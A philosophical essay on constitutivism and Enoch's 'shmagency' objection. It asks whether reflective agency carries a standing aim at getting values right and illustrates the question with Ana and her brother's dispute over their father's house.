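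Defenders of the standing aim ascribe it only to reflective agents, so pluralism does not refute them directly. They could say that reflective agency is one kind among several and has its own goal. But reflective agents may also differ among themselves. One person might step back from an impulse and consult her policies, while another considers how things have been going. Both are asking what to do, but it would take a further argument to show that they are looking for the same thing.

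The professor may offer some support for the standing aim. Millgram says that a person can discover he was wrong "all the way down", even about what would count as a good reason to change his mind. If the professor's old standards were all mistaken, he seems to be guided by something else, and a value realist can say that it is what really matters. A Humean will say that he wanted to live all along and that his policies were getting in the way. The Humean's explanation is at least as good here, since almost everyone wants to live. That kind of explanation would be less natural if the professor came to think that he had cared about the wrong things, and no earlier desire explained the change.

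Ana's brother might change in that way too. A year after the sale, he might find that the money means little to him and that he had been wrong about what his father deserved. But this would show only that he was able to discover his mistake, and he could have that ability without ever having tried to find out whether he was wrong.

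## Whether one could decline the aim

If one of these proposals had succeeded, agency would carry the standing aim, and Ana could tell her brother that, simply because he is an agent, he is already trying to give their father's wishes the weight they deserve. He might reply that he would then rather not be an agent, and that he will go on phoning estate agents and signing contracts whether or not she calls that agency.

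### Enoch's shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a sceptic who accepts everything that constitutivists such as Korsgaard and Velleman say about what agency involves, but asks why he should be an agent. He would be happy to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the required aim, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. Flowerree has since raised the same question about belief.

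The objection relies on a comparison with games. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates it with a chess player in a building about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct move, but that doesn't settle what she should do, because she ought to stop playing and get out.

1. The standards built into an activity give a person reasons only if she has a reason to take part in it.
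2. Agency is like other activities in this respect.
3. So the standards of agency give her reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
4. If that reason is independent of the standards of agency, those standards are not the source of all reasons.
5. So constitutivism cannot be the whole story about where reasons come from.

Enoch is not a sceptic himself. He is a realist about value and thinks that reasons come from somewhere else.

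The brother's reply raises the questions of whether he can avoid having the aim and, if he can't, whether having it gives him any reason to satisfy it. Someone could be stuck with an aim and have no such reason. For example, a man who can't stop himself from counting the stairs is trying to count them, but it may not matter at all whether he gets the number right.

### Whether anyone can stand outside agency

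Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that the comparison with games fails because agency is inescapable in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, since people exercise agency in everything they do intentionally, including playing chess and giving it up. It is also closed under reflection, because wondering whether to go on being an agent involves weighing reasons, which is itself an exercise of agency, whereas wondering whether to go on playing chess is not part of playing chess.

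So a shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is already taking part in the practice he claims not to care about. Ferrero allows that some beings may be truly indifferent to reasons, but he thinks that if one of them happened to utter the sceptic's words, it would pose no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting them.

People can stop being agents, temporarily by falling asleep or permanently by dying, so Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word. He has to do something in his office to begin leaving it, he says, but that doesn't make the office a prison. Ferrero agrees that people can stop being agents. He argues that someone deciding whether to stop is still an agent, and Silverstein accepts this.

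Enoch also suggests that someone who couldn't opt out might still take part half-heartedly, without accepting the aim as his own. Ferrero replies that this makes sense for chess but not for agency. A person forced to play chess at gunpoint might move the pieces without trying to win, and would then be pretending to play. But pretending is an intentional action, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would be one.

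This is a good reply about agency in general, but it is much weaker as a reply about the standing aim. The brother might go through the motions of considering what their father's wishes deserve just to keep Ana quiet. He would then really be an agent while only pretending to have the aim.

Ferrero's defence covers only a thin concept of agency, the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, which he distinguishes from particular conceptions such as Velleman's and Korsgaard's. He thinks that a shmagent who is indifferent only to what Korsgaard calls self-constitution may just be proposing a different conception of agency, and that constitutivists in general needn't worry about him. But Korsgaard would need to worry, as would anyone who says that agents must aim at the truth about value. Although the brother exercises agency in questioning it, he can question the standing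 aim without having it, unless somebody has already shown that whoever asks for reasons has that aim.

A defender might say that the brother shows he has the aim as soon as he asks, "Why should I care what Dad wants?" Kirwin would point out that if he sincerely wants to know, he is trying to get an answer about value right. But he may be asking only what he would gain by caring, or trying to end the conversation.

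### Deciding to set the aim aside

Silverstein distinguishes an internal version of the shmagency question, asked by someone who is already an agent, from an external version, asked by someone who is not. Internal versions are common. People ask whether to take a nap or have another martini, and a soldier may have to decide whether to jump on a grenade to save his comrades.

Enoch suggested that a standard of agency would undermine itself if, by that standard, people should sometimes give up agency. Silverstein disagrees. Suppose that all agents aimed at pleasure, and that the correct action was the one that brought the agent the most pleasure. People often enjoy themselves less when they try too hard to, so by this standard they should sometimes stop deliberating. Stopping would still be correct because of the standard.

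After three nights of worrying about how much her father's wish should count, Ana may be too tired to think clearly. She might reasonably set the standing aim aside by taking a sleeping pill or letting her cousin decide. If she has the aim, she could do this because she wants the right answer and doubts that she can reach it herself. Her brother's refusal is different, since he doesn't claim that ignoring their father's wishes is a good way to do justice to them.

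Ferrero imagines a person who discovers that she has no reason to be an agent. She should then stop responding to reasons at once. But if she took any step to stop because of her discovery, she would be responding to a reason. Ferrero thinks this paradox casts doubt on whether it makes sense to ask agents to justify their agency. No similar paradox arises if a person decides that she has no reason to look for the truth about value. Someone who came to think that nothing was valuable could stop looking.

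Silverstein thinks the external version of the question makes no sense. Only agents can do things for reasons, so a being that isn't an agent has no reason to become one, just as he has no reason to wake up while he is asleep. Enoch could say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction instead. Silverstein replies that he could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and inventing that word would not show that there is a serious question about what rocks should do. He also denies that a shmagent would be much like an agent. If an aim explains what is distinctive about agents, a being without it would resemble an agent about as much as a game with different rules and no board or pieces would resemble chess.

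Leffler (2019) agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but objects that this ignores shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter. Whether such shmagents are possible depends on what they lack. If they can't respond to reasons at all, it is hard to see how they could consider anything. If they lack only an interest in the truth about value, they are easy to imagine, because they would be a lot like Ana's brother. So Silverstein's reply is least convincing against this second kind of shmagent, which is the kind a defender of the value claim most needs it to answer.

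### Whether being stuck with an aim gives one a reason

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch answers his critics by arguing that even if agency has constitutive norms, they may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. If he is right, the aim could be arbitrary even if nobody can avoid having it, just as counting is arbitrary for the man on the stairs even though he can't avoid it.

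He also denies that it matters who asks the question. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, reports his comparison with a philosopher who argues, in a philosophy paper, that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is being incoherent, but if her argument is sound, everyone who writes such papers still has a problem. Similarly, Ferrero may have shown that no shmagent could coherently demand a reason to be an agent, but agents might still need one. Ferrero says that his argument disarms the shmagent rather than refuting him.

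Silverstein's answer is that constitutivists never made reasons depend on having a reason to be an agent. It helps to compare two conditionals.

- Enoch: if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do what the standards of agency require.
- The constitutivist: if you are an agent, you have a reason to do what the standards of agency require.

Anyone who is deciding what to do meets the second condition, whether or not they meet the first. Silverstein adds that agency differs from chess in this respect, because we can ask what a person has reason to do without thinking of her as a chess player, but not without thinking of her as an agent.

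This explains what constitutivists are claiming, but doesn't show that the second conditional is true. Silverstein accepts that they need a further claim about what reasons are. On the view he has in mind, being a reason for action just is being suitably related to the constitutive aim of action. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, argues that constitutivists need a reductive account of this kind. If someone asks why a ladder should have rungs, we can answer that nobody could climb it without them. If they ask why a ladder should help people climb, we can only say that ladders are for climbing. We can't infer what anyone has reason to do from a ladder's purpose until we know how facts about purposes relate to facts about reasons.

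Paakkunainen thinks constitutivists should reject Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent. If such a reason doesn't come from the nature of agency, constitutivism doesn't explain every reason. If it does, constitutivists still have to explain how agency gives rise to reasons, which they had to explain anyway. So having such a reason wouldn't help them, and Paakkunainen doesn't see why lacking one would hurt them. A hundred objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, even if nothing else is red. In the same way, facts about agency could explain why people have certain reasons even if there is no further reason to be an agent.

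I find this convincing as a reply to the demand, but constitutivists still have the harder job of explaining why the standards of agency give people reasons when the standards of games don't. Paakkunainen's example is a game of stealing food from children, with rules for doing it well. Somebody who couldn't stop playing would still have no reason to steal the food.

Paakkunainen sketches an explanation in two steps. Reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account, and good deliberation is deliberation that is good by the standards of agency. The second step is the controversial one. A jewel thief can deliberate well by the standards of jewel thieves while ignoring most of what he has reason to consider, so constitutivists must show that the standards of agency are different. Paakkunainen suggests that they start with an independently plausible account of agency. If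 deliberating well by the standards of agency, so understood, turned out to mean giving weight to exactly the things we already think are reasons, the match would probably not be an accident.

For that to help Ana, the account would have to imply that her brother deliberates badly when he ignores their father's loneliness. Velleman's account doesn't seem to imply this, since the brother makes perfect sense to himself. Smith's does, but only if he can show that an ideal agent would want to help other people. A philosopher could add a concern for others to the definition of good agency, but then the account's match with our judgments would not be evidence for it.

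A value realist can avoid most of this. Paakkunainen distinguishes constitutivism from "tracking" views, on which agents by nature respond to reasons that exist independently of agency. Someone who says that reflective agents aim to get values right, and that those values exist anyway, holds a tracking view. If the brother asks why he should satisfy the aim, she can answer that his father is lonely, without claiming that the aim gives him a reason. But then his father's loneliness would be a reason for him even if he lacked the aim, so it is less clear why she should insist that he has it.

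### Railton on hypothetical reasons

In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997), Railton calls a reason non-hypothetical if it doesn't depend on the agent's contingent ends. Many philosophers think reasons for belief are like this, so that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, however different their goals. Railton asks whether this view has a principled basis, and whether reasons for action could have a similar one. He looks for that basis in what is constitutive of belief and of action.

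Suppose a neighbour tells Ana and her brother that their father cries in the evenings. Both now have a reason to believe that he is lonely, though only Ana wants to know. This reason is non-hypothetical by Railton's definition, but it still depends on their being believers, so it may be hypothetical after all.

The answer depends on who fails to meet the condition. Everyone who could consider the evidence meets the condition "if you are a believer", so it makes no practical difference. For most of the week, the brother doesn't meet the condition "if you are trying to work out how your father is". He would never meet the condition "if you aim at the truth about value" unless every agent has that aim. So a reason to satisfy the standing aim could apply to every agent only if every agent had the aim, and a constitutivist can't use such reasons to show that every agent does.

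Humeans can accept much of this. A reason that came from an end no agent could lack would be non-hypothetical in Railton's sense but would still depend on an end. Enoch's complaint that a constitutive aim may be as arbitrary as a desire shouldn't trouble Humeans, because they think ordinary desires give people reasons. A Humean would therefore agree that the brother would have some reason to satisfy the standing aim if he had it, but would object that he doesn't seem to have it.

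A reason that nobody could escape might still be weak. People can't help wanting to avoid minor discomfort, but they put up with it for almost anything. Leffler raises a related problem for philosophers who answer Enoch by saying that agency is valuable. Unless they can say how much people ought to care about that value, they can't say what the norms based on it require. If the brother did have a faint, unavoidable interest in being right about what his father deserves, the price of a house could easily outweigh it.

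### An agent without the aim

Suppose the brother really has no aim of getting values right. He checks his facts, makes sensible plans and keeps to them. When he is angry with a buyer, he can step back and ask whether shouting would be worth it. But he never tries to find out whether what he wants is worth wanting, and he wouldn't be interested if someone told him. A defender of the standing aim could say that he is not an agent, is a different kind of agent, or is a defective one.

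It would be odd to say he is not an agent, since he can reflect on his inclinations and act on the result. The defender could add the standing aim to the definition of a reflective agent, but then the universal claim would be true only because of how she defines the term. Her definition would also excuse him too easily. If Silverstein is right that only agents have reasons for action, a brother who wasn't an agent would have no reason to do anything, not even to keep his promise to the buyer.

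Railton and Clark's problem about bad action arises here too. The defender can still say that the brother is not one of us, but Railton, whom Silverstein quotes, calls this "xenophobia, not criticism." Aristotle thought that an eye that can't see is an eye in name only. If the brother is likewise an agent in name only, Ana can't accuse him of being a bad agent.

Calling Ana's brother a different kind of agent is more natural, especially if Millgram is right that agency takes several forms. The defender could then say that Ana's kind has the standing aim and her brother's doesn't. Most people might even be Ana's kind, with a few exceptions like her brother. But Ana and her brother can both reflect, so the defender would have to give up the claim that every reflective agent has the aim.

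Her best option is to call him defective, because we can criticize a defective agent. But if she explains the defect by saying, like Korsgaard, that action comes in degrees, Silverstein will object that the worse someone behaves, the less the standards of action apply to what he does. She would do better to separate what makes something an agent from what makes it a good one. Silverstein considers a definition of this kind for houses, on which a house is something *for* providing shelter, whether or not it succeeds. A house with a hole in its roof can then be fully a house and a very bad one.

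The defender could say that the purpose of reflective agency is to get facts and values right, even in people who don't try to. A house can get its purpose from its builder, but it is less clear what would give agency this purpose. Natural selection presumably favoured some of our capacities, but for the reasons Papineau gave about knuckles, this wouldn't oblige anyone to use them in a particular way. She also can't say that the brother gives his own agency this purpose by pursuing it, because we are supposing that he doesn't. She is left with a normative aim, a standard that he isn't trying to meet but still falls short of.

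Which of these labels we choose doesn't affect what he will do. If Ana is wondering whether to let him manage their father's money, she needs to know what he cares about and whether he keeps his word. Calling him defective doesn't show that he has a reason to change, any more than it would with a burglar. A realist will say that he has a reason because their father is lonely, but that claim doesn't depend on what kind of agent he is. If Ana wants him to care, taking him to see their father on a bad evening would do more than calling him defective.
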